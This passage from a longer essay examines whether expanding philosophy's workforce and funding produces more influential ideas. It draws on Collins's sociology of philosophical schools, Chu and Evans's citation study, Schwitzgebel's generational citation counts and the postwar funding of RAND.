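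A λ between 0.5 and 1 seems a reasonable guess for philosophy as a whole. In that range, doubling the number of equally able researchers would initially produce 41 to 100 per cent more new ideas of all kinds, including ones that other philosophers had no time to read.

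## How many new ideas can a field attend to at once?

Suppose every philosopher in a field writes one paper a year and reads 100 by other people. The average paper then has 100 readers however large the field is, because each extra author is also an extra reader. But if the field grows from 1,000 people to 2,000, the share of the year's papers that each person reads falls from a tenth to a twentieth. At most 100 papers a year can reach everyone in the field, and doubling the number of philosophers does not raise that limit.

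An idea may be worth having even if only 100 people read about it, but a field cannot accept an idea that most of its members have never come across. Extra money may therefore increase the supply of ideas much more than their acceptance. The main evidence comes from a sociologist's history of philosophical schools and a study of citations in 241 academic subjects.

### Collins's law of small numbers

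*The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), by the American sociologist Randall Collins, is a history of philosophers in Asia and the West. Collins says that rival schools compete for limited attention, which he calls the "attention space".

Collins's theory begins with face-to-face conversation. Lundberg (2014) explains in *Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis* that Collins regards a good seminar as a kind of ritual. It needs at least two people in the same place, some barrier to outsiders, a common focus and a shared mood. The focus and the mood strengthen each other, and people come away with what Collins calls emotional energy, a lasting confidence and drive. People with a lot of it work harder and attempt bigger problems.

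Beginners get the most energy from contact with leading philosophers. They also learn which questions are open and how to argue about them. People far from the centre hear about new ideas only after several rounds of debate. Collins therefore expects many leading philosophers to have studied under leading philosophers of the previous generation.

A pupil who only repeats her teacher gets little attention. To become known, she has to combine inherited ideas in a new way and reject something others believe. For example, Rudolf Carnap and Martin Heidegger both came from the circle of the German philosopher Heinrich Rickert. By the 1930s they belonged to opposing movements, logical positivism and existential phenomenology, and members of each regarded the other's work as a prime example of meaningless philosophy.

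If new ideas come from opposition, a school without rivals will tend to stagnate. Once there are two schools, somebody can form a third by attacking both. But every school also needs allies and pupils. When there are more than about six schools, they struggle to recruit enough people and stay distinct, and some die out with their members. A sceptic may also reject all the existing positions, or a synthesiser may merge several into one. Collins concludes that usually only three to six schools last beyond one or two generations of about 33 years each. He calls this the "law of small numbers".

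In this theory, money affects philosophy indirectly. Political and economic changes create or destroy the institutions that employ philosophers, such as universities, monasteries and royal courts, and philosophers then regroup around the new sources of support. In the early nineteenth century, German universities began to offer careers based on original research. The Idealists, who thought that reality in some sense consisted of ideas, led the reform and took advantage of the new posts. Collins (2002) points out in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* that they soon split into rival camps around Fichte, Schelling, Hegel and others, because their success had left room for several camps. Groups that are losing support merge their doctrines instead.

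On this account, a new source of funding could set off a burst of creativity by changing who argues with whom, while spending the same amount on more posts of the existing kind might do very little.

### Philosophers and their contacts

Collins studied philosophers in ancient Greece, medieval Europe, the Islamic world, the modern West, China, India and Japan. He ranked them by how many pages they got in histories of philosophy. According to a 1999 review of his book in The New York Review of Books, he classed 136 as major, 366 as secondary and 2,152 as minor.

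He then traced who had known whom. For Greek philosophy between 600 BC and AD 600, the averages that Lundberg reproduces are as follows:

| | Dominant | Major | Secondary | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of philosophers | 8 | 20 | 68 | 237 |
| Contacts with predecessors and contemporaries | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Contacts with pupils | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The more important philosophers had more contacts, as the theory predicts, and their contacts tended to be important too. Of the 28 dominant and major philosophers, 18 knew another member of that group.

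This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ancient writers had far more reason to record the teachers and pupils of Plato than those of a philosopher they considered unimportant. As Lundberg points out, successful philosophers also attract contacts because they are successful, whereas Collins's argument requires the contacts to come first. The averages cannot show which came first.

Greece after Socrates illustrates the law well. After the Athenians executed Socrates in 399 BC, his followers took his ideas in different directions. Plato founded the Academy, Euclides founded a school in Megara and Phaedo founded one in Elis. The Cynics taught that a good life requires hardly any possessions, and the Cyrenaics that it consists of pleasure. There were more schools than the attention space could hold for long, which Collins calls a "small numbers crisis" in a section heading of *The Sociology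 of Philosophies*.

Aristotle, Epicurus and the Stoic Zeno later founded their own schools, and most of the earlier ones faded. Collins argues that for several centuries philosophy had four main schools: Plato's Academy, the Aristotelians, the Stoics and the Epicureans.

But limited attention may not be the reason. The four schools owned property and had a steady income, which may be why they survived. Collins himself says that philosophers with secure support can withstand any amount of criticism without giving up their basic ideas. He describes the four schools as carrying on traditional disputes, with some refinements but no change of position, although the Academy did turn to scepticism for nearly two centuries. Funding can apparently keep a school of thought alive for a very long time without making it more creative.

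### Competing for the same places

If Collins is right, a larger profession mostly means more competition. Suppose five schools lead a field of 1,000 philosophers, and five still lead it when there are 2,000. One philosopher in 200 could have founded a leading school before the growth, but only one in 400 could afterwards. Collins thinks most of the others will lose heart or settle for a smaller role, such as applying a famous theory to a narrow subject or writing about a more famous philosopher.

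Good ideas can also lose out in this competition. Arthur Schopenhauer had studied with Fichte and had excellent connections, but hardly anyone took notice when he lectured in Berlin in 1820. Hegel was lecturing there at the same time, other Idealists had taken the remaining places, and readers saw Schopenhauer's philosophy as another version of Fichte's. He found an audience only in the 1850s and 1860s, after philosophers had turned against Hegel. Collins believes that there are often more good ideas than places, and that most people in Schopenhauer's position do not live long enough to see fashions change.

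A larger profession could still benefit if the extra competition improved the ideas that get attention. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 is about 2.75 above it, a modest gain for twice the work. The gain would be much larger if a few ideas were worth far more than the rest, as the survey evidence on researchers' productivity suggests they might be. But these gains depend on the field picking out the best ideas, and in Collins's theory a well-connected philosopher has a large advantage over a better but unknown one.

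Collins also warns that a university system can support many intellectuals and produce little that is new. *Collins on Academic Stagnation* (2009), a blog post that quotes the warning, lists the forms Collins thinks stagnation can take. Scholars may forget earlier ideas, confine themselves to commenting on classics, or refine their technical language until outsiders cannot see the point of their work. Collins thinks present-day universities encourage all of these, and the blogger largely agrees.

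### How reliable is the law?

Collins's data come from history books, and historians have to simplify. If they like to organise a chapter around four or five schools, the law of small numbers could appear to hold even in a period that had twenty. Collins did avoid short surveys, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books notes that he used detailed, scholarly works such as the Cambridge histories, which name hundreds of obscure philosophers. But historians who write in that much detail can still group those philosophers into five schools.

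The same reviewer suspected that the upper limit of six came from traditional lists of Indian and Chinese philosophy, each of which has six classical schools. In modern Western philosophy, he counted no more than about three in any one country. He also found some of the rankings odd. Collins ranks Herbert Spencer as a major philosopher, although few experts ever took him seriously. He ranks Bernard Bolzano in Prague and Giambattista Vico in Naples as only secondary, although both did important work with nobody of their own stature to talk to. Collins also maintains that every community has two major philosophers in each generation, but to reach that number he has to include Anaximander, whose surviving writing is a single sentence.

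Even so, the reviewer accepted the limits as roughly right. He thought a philosopher busy with her own ideas can know only two or three rival positions well enough to argue against them. This reason for a limit is plausible, and it does not depend on how historians write.

Collins's own numbers suggest that there is some room for more leading philosophers, whatever the limit on schools. Lundberg gives Collins's totals for Europe between 1600 and 1900 as 19 major, 61 secondary and 350 minor philosophers over nine generations, or about 48 per generation. The Greek table covers 36 generations, with about nine philosophers in each. Europe therefore had about five times as many recorded philosophers per generation, but less than three times as many major ones (2.1 compared with 0.8, counting the dominant ones as major). These figures imply an elasticity of about 0.6, so doubling the number of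 philosophers would go with about 50 per cent more leading ones. However, the comparison rests on only two cases, much Greek philosophy is lost, and historians may have applied different standards to the two periods.

#### Flattering the winners

The sociologist Steve Fuller (2000), in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, thinks that Collins trusts philosophers too much. Philosophers wrote the histories Collins used, and they gave the most space to ideas that led to their own. Fuller thinks Collins's account therefore reflects how philosophers already see their field, with metaphysics and epistemology (the theory of knowledge) in the lead and the analytic philosophy of English-speaking departments as the most successful school of the present. He had hoped it would show how the winners got to the top.

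This matters most for ethics. Collins (2000) argued in *Reflexivity and social embeddedness in the history of ethical philosophies* that disputes about values had changed the direction of philosophy much less than disputes about reality and knowledge, and that positions on values tend to stay the same for very long periods. Fuller replies that many great philosophers regarded their ethics as the purpose of the rest of their work. He adds that much of the interesting recent work in ethics has taken place in medicine, law, business and engineering, which histories of philosophy mostly leave out. If so, a funder who wants useful ethics need not worry too much about how little room those histories have.

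Lundberg mainly objects that Collins never shows emotional energy at work. Collins infers it from the outcomes it is supposed to explain, and he makes no detailed study of letters, diaries or conferences, even for modern periods with plenty of records. Lundberg also points out that other theories, such as Pierre Bourdieu's, predict competition among philosophers equally well. These objections are a serious problem for Collins's account of what drives philosophers, but less of a problem for the law of small numbers, which could hold because people have limited time to read.

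#### Separate specialties

A growing profession could also get around the limit by adding specialties. Collins accepts that every discipline and specialty has its own attention space, and he says that dividing a field into specialties opens up careers and reduces conflict. Twenty specialties with five leading positions each would have a hundred in total.

This makes the law less discouraging but harder to test. If a critic found twelve lively schools in one period, Collins could reply that they belonged to three different specialties. Almost any number of schools would fit the law unless there were an independent way to tell where one attention space ends and another begins.

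Philosophers still compete to some extent for the attention of the whole profession. About one in six entries in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* cites David Lewis, and those entries cover many specialties. Presumably only a few people can be read that widely, however many specialties there are.

Another reason for caution is that the law concerns only schools that outlast a generation or two. Dozens of new positions could flourish for ten years and then disappear without contradicting it, and some might be useful in the meantime.

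### What happens when a field publishes more

A study of citations avoids some of these problems, because it relies on what researchers cited at the time and not on what historians remembered. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. The papers came from the Web of Science, an index of academic publications that sorts them into 241 subjects. Chu and Evans wanted to know whether publishing more papers in a year helps new ideas to replace old ones. They expected it to make this harder, for two reasons.

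When readers and referees have too much to read, they stop considering each paper on its merits and classify it by how it relates to work they already know. A paper that doesn't resemble anything familiar is less likely to be published or read. Authors respond by linking their work to famous papers, which then gain even more citations.

The other reason is competition among the new papers. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, a single grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small avalanches get in one another's way and none goes far. Similarly, a promising paper normally spreads from one group of readers to the next, but if too many others appear at the same time, readers move on to them before it has spread through the field.

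The citation records fit both ideas. As electrical and electronic engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1 per cent of papers rose from 8.6 to 16.7 per cent, while the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7 per cent to just over 20 per cent.

The canon, the small set of works that nearly everyone in a field cites, was also more stable in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each field every year and measured the correlation between each ranking and the next, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means one year's order didn't help predict the next. The predicted correlation rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers on average lost no citations from one year to the next, while papers just outside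 the top 1 per cent lost about 17 per cent.

New papers that reached the top also did so faster in larger fields. Among papers from 1980 that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1 per cent of their field, the typical one took nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than a year in a field with 100,000. Readers in a small field can discover a good paper gradually, but in a very large one a paper that doesn't become famous almost at once probably never will.

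### Disruptive papers

Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which compares later papers that build on a new work alone with those that still cite its sources. In its usual form, a paper's score is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. Suppose that 60 later papers cite a new article alone, 20 cite it along with something from its reference list, and 120 cite only works from that list. Its score is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. A positive score means that most people who cite the article no longer cite what it was based on. A negative score means that they treat it as an addition to existing work.

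The table shows the percentages that Chu and Evans report and the number of papers each implies. "Highly disruptive" papers are those that score in the top 5 per cent.

| Papers per year | Share with a positive score | Number | Share highly disruptive | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49 per cent | 490 | 8.8 per cent | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27 per cent | 2,700 | 3.6 per cent | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13 per cent | 13,000 | 0.6 per cent | 600 |

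The share of disruptive papers falls steeply as a field grows, but their number still rises. A field that grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 has about four times as many highly disruptive ones. Growing from 10,000 to 100,000 increases their number by only about two thirds.

#### Where philosophy stands

There seems to be no published count of philosophy papers that matches this scale, so the figures here are rough estimates. The 50 philosophy journals with known acceptance rates would publish 1,500 papers a year if they averaged thirty each, as *The Journal of Philosophy* does, and there are many other journals. If each of the roughly 7,700 philosophers in the target population of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey published one paper a year, the total would be about 7,700. Philosophy therefore probably produces a few thousand papers a year, which is towards the lower end of the scale.

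The three percentages for papers with a positive score lie close to the curve

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −0.04 − 0.93 log₁₀(*N*/1,000),

where *p* is the disruptive share and *N* is the number of papers a year. At 2,000 papers, *p* is about 42 per cent. Doubling a field from 1,000 papers would therefore lower the disruptive share by about seven percentage points, from 49 to 42. The number of disruptive papers would rise from 490 to about 840, an increase of roughly 70 per cent. The number of highly disruptive papers would rise by about half if it grew steadily between the first two rows of the table.

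Doubling philosophy's output would lower the disruptive share by about seven percentage points if the estimate of 1,500 papers is right, and by five or six if 7,700 is right. Either way, philosophy would still be far smaller than the fields whose canon hardly changes.

#### Size or age?

These calculations depend on the growth in papers causing the change, and Chu and Evans say they cannot establish that it does. Fields tend to grow as they get older. Researchers in a young field may try many approaches, settle on the most fruitful one and then attract more people, in which case the stable canon would come before the growth.

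Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tried to separate the effects of size and age by comparing each subject with itself over time and adjusting for the calendar year. After these adjustments, a tenfold increase in the number of papers was associated with a rise of only 0.09 in the correlation between one year's ranking and the next, about the same as fifteen years of ageing. Without the adjustments, the rise was about 0.25, so most of the difference between small and large fields seems to come from something other than size.

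At the adjusted rate, doubling the number of philosophy papers would raise the correlation by less than 0.03. Chu and Evans report no similar adjustment for disruption. If the effect on disruption shrank in the same proportion, the loss would be less than three points instead of seven.

They did find direct signs that growth changes how people cite. In electrical engineering, the same researchers cited the most famous papers more often when the field was larger, even if they had started out when it was small. When the field had ten times as many papers, the chance that a given citation went to the top 1 per cent was about two percentage points higher.

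A stable canon does not always mean a stagnant field. The most-cited article in molecular biology has held first place since 1982. It describes a method of measuring small amounts of protein, and researchers can keep citing a useful method while the rest of the field changes. Chu and Evans concede that it would be hard to call molecular biology stagnant.

#### What the measure misses

A positive score shows only a pattern of citations. If a paper has been cited only once, whether its score is positive depends on what else that one author cited, so a paper that almost everyone ignored can look highly original. A longer reference list also tends to lower a paper's score, because later authors who cite the paper are more likely to cite something on the list too.

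Both problems could be serious in philosophy, where citation counts are small. If referees' demands have made reference lists longer, a paper from 2020 might score lower than one from 1960 even if its argument was just as original. Philosophers also cite many books. If a database omits a paper's references to books, it won't record that later authors cited the same books, and the paper will look more disruptive than it was.

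*Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2023) checked for some of these problems. Zeng and colleagues compared papers' disruption scores with the number of citations they received in their first five years, mainly using about 480,000 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society. Papers with positive scores received more citations than average before 1960 but fewer than average after 2000. The change remained when they left out papers with fewer than ten citations and when they allowed for the length of reference lists.

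They also tried measures of originality that ignore later citations. One was whether a paper cited older works than most, and the other was whether it combined references that authors seldom cite together. On both measures, the more original papers gradually became less common. The trend was similar in the social sciences and four other data sets.

As Chu and Evans would predict, disruptive papers did worse in the larger specialties within physics. But disruption was only weakly correlated with citations in every period. Yearly correlations moved from slightly above 0.1 in some early years to slightly below −0.1 in some later ones. Zeng and colleagues did not study philosophy.

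### Too many schools or too many papers?

Collins describes a limit on how many rival schools can last, and he thinks it was much the same in ancient Athens as in modern universities. Chu and Evans describe a different limit, on how far a new paper can spread, and they find that spreading gets steadily harder as the number of papers grows.

The difference matters to a funder. If the problem is too many papers, a field could safely double its researchers if each published half as much. Chu and Evans recommend that universities reward fewer and deeper contributions, and that the most prestigious journals reserve space for work that departs from the canon. Such changes would not help with Collins's limit, because twice as many philosophers would still be competing to found the same few schools, even if each wrote only one excellent book.

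On either account, adding people to a new specialty avoids more of the problem than adding them to an existing one. In Collins's theory, a new specialty creates new leading places. On Chu and Evans's curve, two separate fields with 1,000 papers each would produce about 980 disruptive papers a year, compared with 840 in a single field of 2,000. The real advantage is probably smaller, because most of the difference between small and large fields may not be due to size.

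The drawback is that an idea can succeed in a specialty without other philosophers hearing of it. If fifty people work on the ethics of organ donation, one of them could persuade all the others without influencing the rest of the profession. That would be a failure for someone who hopes that philosophers will converge on the big questions. But a hospital could still get a better rule for allocating kidneys if someone on its ethics committee reads the specialists' work.

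## What happened when English-speaking philosophy grew quickly after the war?

Between 1950 and 1980 the number of students at American colleges rose from 2.4 million to 11.6 million, and universities hired thousands of academics to teach them. Philosophy departments grew too, because of student numbers and the rising prestige of higher education, not because philosophers had recently had many good ideas. The expansion is therefore a kind of natural experiment on what a larger profession produces, although the records are poor and there is no comparison group.

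### How much did the profession grow?

No count of American philosophy teachers seems to cover the whole period. The best substitute is the membership of the American Philosophical Association, the profession's main society. Soames's *Analytic Philosophy in America* (2006) gives this figure for each decade. The student numbers come from Schwitzgebel's *Age Effects on SEP Citation* (2019).

| Year | Members of the association | College students |
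|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 747 | not given |
| 1950 | 1,248 | 2.4 million |
| 1960 | 1,984 | 3.6 million |
| 1970 | 2,725 | 8.0 million |
| 1980 | 5,125 | 11.6 million |

The association's membership quadrupled between 1950 and 1980, but it is an imperfect guide to the number of teachers. In the 1960s student numbers more than doubled, while membership rose by only 37 per cent. In the 1970s student growth slowed to 45 per cent, but membership rose by 88 per cent. Perhaps many of the people universities hired in the 1960s didn't join until the 1970s.

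The leading departments left better records. The historian Jonathan Strassfeld used course catalogues to count the professors of all ranks in eleven of these departments. Verhaegh (2025), in *The Analytic Turn in American Philosophy*, gives his averages as 6.3 per department in 1945 and 17.3 in 1969, which implies about 120 extra posts. Strassfeld (2018), in *American Divide*, found that the elite departments hired their own graduates almost exclusively. This is partly a result of his method, since he identified the leading departments by whose graduates taught in them, as he explained on Leiter Reports (2016).

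Doctorates are harder to trace because federal education statistics combined philosophy with religious studies until the late 1980s, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients from U.S. colleges and universities* reports that American universities awarded 8,773 doctorates across all fields in 1958, 33,755 in 1973 and 31,019 in 1980. If philosophy followed the same path, the supply of new philosophers peaked just as growth in student numbers was slowing. For comparison, Daily Nous' *Slight Decline in Number of Philosophy PhDs* (2015) gives 494 philosophy doctorates for 2013 and 451 for 2014.

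### One generation at the top

The people who filled the new posts still dominate the subject. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Not-So-Silent Generation in Philosophy*, sorted the authors most cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by date of birth. Of the top 25, 14 were from the Silent Generation, born in 1928–1945, and only four were baby boomers, born in 1946–1964. In his 2010 count, the figures were 16 and two.

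The generations differ in length, so the table below also gives the number of authors per ten years of births.

| Born | Top 25 | Per ten birth years | Top 100 or so | Per ten birth years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1927 | 6 | 2.1 | 25 | 8.9 |
| 1928–1945 | 14 | 7.8 | 47 | 26.1 |
| 1946–1964 | 4 | 2.1 | 27 | 14.2 |
| 1965–1980 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.9 |

The different lengths of the periods don't explain the gap, because it was even wider when Schwitzgebel compared two periods of exactly fifteen years in his first post on the subject, in 2011. Fifteen of the top 25 were born in 1931–1945, including David Lewis, Saul Kripke, Thomas Nagel and Jerry Fodor, and two were born in 1946–1960, Martha Nussbaum and Philip Kitcher.

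A more obvious worry is that older philosophers have had longer to collect citations, and the boomers might simply need more time. Schwitzgebel thinks otherwise, for several reasons. The encyclopedia cites work from 2011–2013 the most, and by then Lewis, Bernard Williams and Robert Nozick were dead and the surviving members of their generation were in their late sixties or older. That generation's leading philosophers had done their most influential work decades earlier. This is weak evidence on its own, because the encyclopedia is biased towards recent work.

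Changes in rank are more informative. Schwitzgebel compared the 2010 and 2024 lists on a logarithmic scale, on which a fall from 10th place to 20th counts as much as one from 100th to 200th. The Silent Generation fell by 0.19 on average, equivalent to slipping from 10th to 12th, so its members were already past their peak. The boomers also fell, by 0.09, even though philosophers tend to be most discussed between the ages of about 55 and 70. Only those born from 1965 onwards rose, by 0.21, equivalent to moving from 100th to 81st.

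Age does explain a little of the gap, since the boomers went from two places in the top 25 to four. If the gap kept closing at that rate, the two generations would have equal numbers in the top 25 in about 35 years, when the youngest boomers would be 95.

### In the shade

Schwitzgebel's explanation is mainly about timing. Philosophers born in the 1930s and early 1940s looked for work when universities were desperate for teachers, and some got jobs at famous departments after a single phone call. They filled the journals with replies to one another, and their work from the 1970s set the questions for the next two decades. Most boomers reached the job market in the 1980s, when elite universities had few openings and the people above them were in mid-career. They "grew in the shade", and much of what they wrote was a reaction to older philosophers such as Lewis, Kripke and Nagel.

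He suspects that the overshadowing was strongest in the study of language, mind, knowledge and metaphysics, and somewhat weaker in ethics and political philosophy. In a comment on the 2019 post, the philosopher Thomas Hurka, a baby boomer himself, confirmed that the job market of the early 1980s was terrible.

Brian Weatherson (2011) pointed out in *Where are the baby boomer philosophers?* that if a hiring boom produced this pattern, other subjects should show it too. The evidence so far is little more than anecdote. One of his readers counted seven boomers in the top twenty of a ranking of political scientists, which is low for such a large generation but much higher than in philosophy. A mathematician saw no shortage of boomers in his field. Weatherson later took a quick look at mathematics and economics and found a weaker pattern than in philosophy.

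One possible reason for the difference is that young philosophers depend much more than young mathematicians on established people finding their questions interesting, since a young mathematician who proves a famous conjecture becomes known no matter who dominates the field. If so, an early start is worth more in philosophy than in subjects where everyone can check a result.

### Had they taken the easy problems?

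Schwitzgebel thinks demography is only part of the explanation. He argues that the Silent Generation was the first in which most English-speaking philosophers took atheism and scientific materialism for granted. Earlier philosophers who held such views had to spend their time defending them. This generation had enough people to work out together instead what the mind, meaning and value would be like in a purely physical world, an enormous task that nobody had done before.

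On this account, the boomers did less well because the best work was already done. One reader of the 2011 post recalled his adviser saying that Lewis had picked gold ingots off the ground, while younger philosophers were left grinding through the waste from other people's mines. In Jones's equation, this is a low φ, meaning that each discovery makes the next one harder. Schwitzgebel replied that it would be odd if ingots had suddenly appeared in the 1960s after centuries of nobody noticing them. He argued that a change of approach must have revealed them, and that another change could reveal more.

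The two explanations are compatible, but the secular one accounts for fewer of the names on the list. Ronald Dworkin, Joseph Raz and Nozick, who were among the fifteen in 2011, made their names largely in the philosophy of law and politics, where materialism matters less than in the philosophy of mind.

### Is it the encyclopedia?

The SEP citation count might also understate the boomers' importance, because it favours people who wrote on many subjects within mainstream English-language philosophy. Hurka pointed out that books in ethics have become narrower. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* bear on dozens of topics, while boomers such as Larry Temkin and Shelly Kagan wrote very good books each on a single topic, equality for Temkin and desert for Kagan. Peter Singer, born in 1946, has probably changed more people's behaviour than anyone in the top 25,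 but he came only 103rd in 2010, because applied ethics takes up a small part of the encyclopedia.

This objection is strong, especially for anybody who cares about ethics in practice. But it may describe an effect of growth rather than a rival explanation. People in a crowded profession have a reason to specialize, and Schwitzgebel wondered whether the boomers had narrowed their work in response to the situation they found.

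### Which philosophers did the money buy?

Drawing on an archival study of Princeton, Yale and Columbia, Sander Verhaegh adds that expansion changed the kind of philosophy universities paid for. In the 1940s, the professors who ran these departments mostly kept out analytic philosophers, especially those who worked on logic and science. When their successors decided to hire some, they found very few, because hardly anyone had trained them. Herbert Feigl, who ran a centre for the philosophy of science in Minnesota, wrote that he received dozens of inquiries a year and could not help: "We just haven't produced enough 'offspring'."

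Universities bid for the same few philosophers. Princeton nearly doubled Carl Hempel's salary between 1956 and 1966, from $12,000 to $23,500, while prices rose by 19 per cent. It also gave him a semester free of teaching every year. Harvard promised W. V. O. Quine that he would never have to run the department. Verhaegh argues that administrators then treated a philosopher's market price as a measure of his quality, which made analytic philosophers seem even more desirable.

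Private money helped decide which departments rose. In 1961 Laurance Rockefeller set up a fund for Princeton's philosophy department, which used it to hire more people and free professors from teaching. Columbia was short of cash and lost one candidate after another. Yale could afford to compete but preferred to protect its older, less technical style, and four of its philosophers left for Pittsburgh within two years. In national surveys between 1957 and 1982, Princeton rose from sixth place to first, while Yale fell from second to thirteenth. By 1969 about two thirds of the philosophers in the eleven departments Strassfeld studied were analytic.

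Trained people were so scarce that much of the new money went on higher pay and lighter teaching for those already in demand, though the lighter teaching did give them more time for research. Verhaegh's history also explains why an encyclopedia of mainstream philosophy cites these particular people, since they defined the mainstream. It doesn't explain why the boomers are cited so much less, because most of them were analytic philosophers too.

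### More talent, or the same few places?

Two accounts of growth fit the top of Schwitzgebel's list. In the first, universities hired many more philosophers in the 1960s and got many more good ones, and the boomers produced fewer leading figures because fewer of them found jobs. In the second, there is room for only a limited number of leading figures, as in Collins's theory of rival schools, and the people who arrived first took the places. The difference matters to funders because, if the places are limited, a burst of hiring may help one generation partly at the expense of the next.

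The most useful missing figure is the number of philosophers hired from each generation. Per birth year, the Silent Generation has 3.7 times as many authors in the top 25 as the boomers. If universities also gave permanent jobs to 3.7 times as many philosophers from the Silent Generation per birth year, those with jobs had the same chance of reaching the top in either generation, and hiring alone would explain the gap. If universities hired only 1.5 times as many, a boomer with a job had about 40 per cent of the older philosopher's chance. The ages of the American Philosophical Association's members, which one of Weatherson's readers suggested checking, would do much to settle this.

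The only evidence so far is a hint from further down the 2019 list. Philosophers born in 1920–1945 held 33 of the top 50 places (1.3 per birth year) and boomers held seven (0.4). Among all 295 philosophers on the list, 129 were from the older group (5.0 per birth year) and 113 were boomers (5.9). Boomers were scarce only near the top, but a shortage of boomers in the profession should have made them scarce throughout the list. This favours the explanation that places at the top are limited. It is far from conclusive, because as time passes people keep citing a generation's most famous members and forget the rest, which Schwitzgebel calls the winnowing of greats. The older generation may therefore once have filled the lower ranks as well.

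Philosophers born after 1964 offer another test. Hiring recovered in the late 1990s, and Schwitzgebel predicted in 2011 that this generation would eventually overshadow the boomers. In 2024, when its members were aged 44 to 59, David Chalmers was the only one in the top 25. The boomers had two in 2010, when they were aged 46 to 64. So there is no sign yet that a better job market has produced another group of leading figures, though it is too early to be sure.

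Countries that expanded their universities later than the United States could provide another test. If growth produces leading philosophers, those countries should have produced their own a decade or two later. If there is room for only a limited number of leading philosophers, and all English-speaking philosophers compete for the same places, Americans would already have taken most of them.

None of these comparisons measures the quality of ideas. To measure that, specialists could rate papers from the 1970s and the 1990s without being told who wrote them, although they would recognize the famous ones.

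### Where are the new Kants?

The profession has grown far more over a longer period than it did after the war. In *The Base Rate of Kant* (2012), Schwitzgebel asks why nobody in recent times has had as large and broad an influence as John Locke, David Hume or Immanuel Kant, who lived within little more than a century of one another. He thinks the number of philosophers has grown about a hundredfold since then. If outstanding philosophers were a fixed share of the profession, there should now be hundreds of philosophers of Kant's stature.

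He concludes that the share is the wrong measure. A field can absorb a transformative idea perhaps once a generation, because few people will retrain every ten years for the newest theory. The number of Kants should therefore depend on the number of generations, however many philosophers each contains. Three in one century and none in the next two would then not be very surprising. Taken literally, this argument would make the elasticity of Kants with respect to philosophers zero.

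But being a Kant depends partly on standing out, as one of his readers showed with a simple calculation. If Hume was the best of 10,000 philosophers and each generation had 1,000, he would have no equal for ten generations. If each generation had 10,000, someone as good would appear in every one. There would be ten times as many philosophers of Hume's ability, but none would stand out as he did, because each would soon be replaced.

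Schwitzgebel mentions another reason the benefits of growth could be hard to see. When a philosopher has a powerful new idea about knowledge today, dozens of others can quickly apply it to ethics or the philosophy of mind, and they get some of the credit. Kant had to do most of that work himself. A larger profession might therefore spread a good idea faster than a small one did, but have fewer philosophers who are regarded as great.

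## What did military money do for decision theory, game theory and social choice?

After the war, universities hired philosophers mainly to teach, while the American armed forces paid for research on a few abstract questions about rational choice. Decision theory is about how one person should choose when unsure what will happen. Game theory is about situations where the result of each person's choice depends on what others choose, and social choice theory is about ways of turning many people's preferences into one group decision. All three lie between philosophy, mathematics and economics, and philosophers now use them to study morality, politics and language.

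### Bombers and basic research

During the Second World War the US Army Air Forces came to rely on civilian scientists, and their commander, General Henry Arnold, wanted to keep some of them afterwards. He and General Curtis LeMay found $10 million in unspent war funds to do this, according to Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*. Project RAND (for "research and development") started work by March 1946 as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company. It had more than 200 professional staff in less than two years, according to Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997). In May 1948 it became an independent non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which provided $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. About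 twenty years after its founding, RAND had nearly 1,200 staff (Time's *Defense Top Hand at Rand*).

Most of the money went to weapons research. By Hounshell's figures for early 1949, missiles, electronics and aircraft took 62 per cent of the research budget, while mathematics got 12 per cent and economics 6. At those shares, $1.8 million of the original $10 million would have gone to mathematics and economics, and only part of that to game theory.

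The researchers had much freedom. Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* explains that RAND could start its own projects and turn down Air Force requests. Prasad and Schneider say that in the 1950s Air Force contracts made up 56 per cent of its work and other sponsors' projects 7 per cent, which left more than a third for research it chose itself. Department heads controlled their budgets and hiring. The average age of the staff in 1950 was under 30. Colleagues criticised one another's drafts fiercely. RAND paid the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, $200 a month for the ideas he had while shaving. It also invited many academics for the summer, when mathematicians, economists and philosophers worked in the same corridors.

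The navy mostly paid academics to keep working at their universities. President Truman established the Office of Naval Research in August 1946, and for four years it was the main source of government money for research in American universities. Its mathematics programme, under Mina Rees, spent four fifths of its money on applied mathematics and computing devices, but more than a third of its contracts had theoretical aims (Kjeldsen 2003, *New Mathematical Disciplines and Research in the Wake of World War II*).

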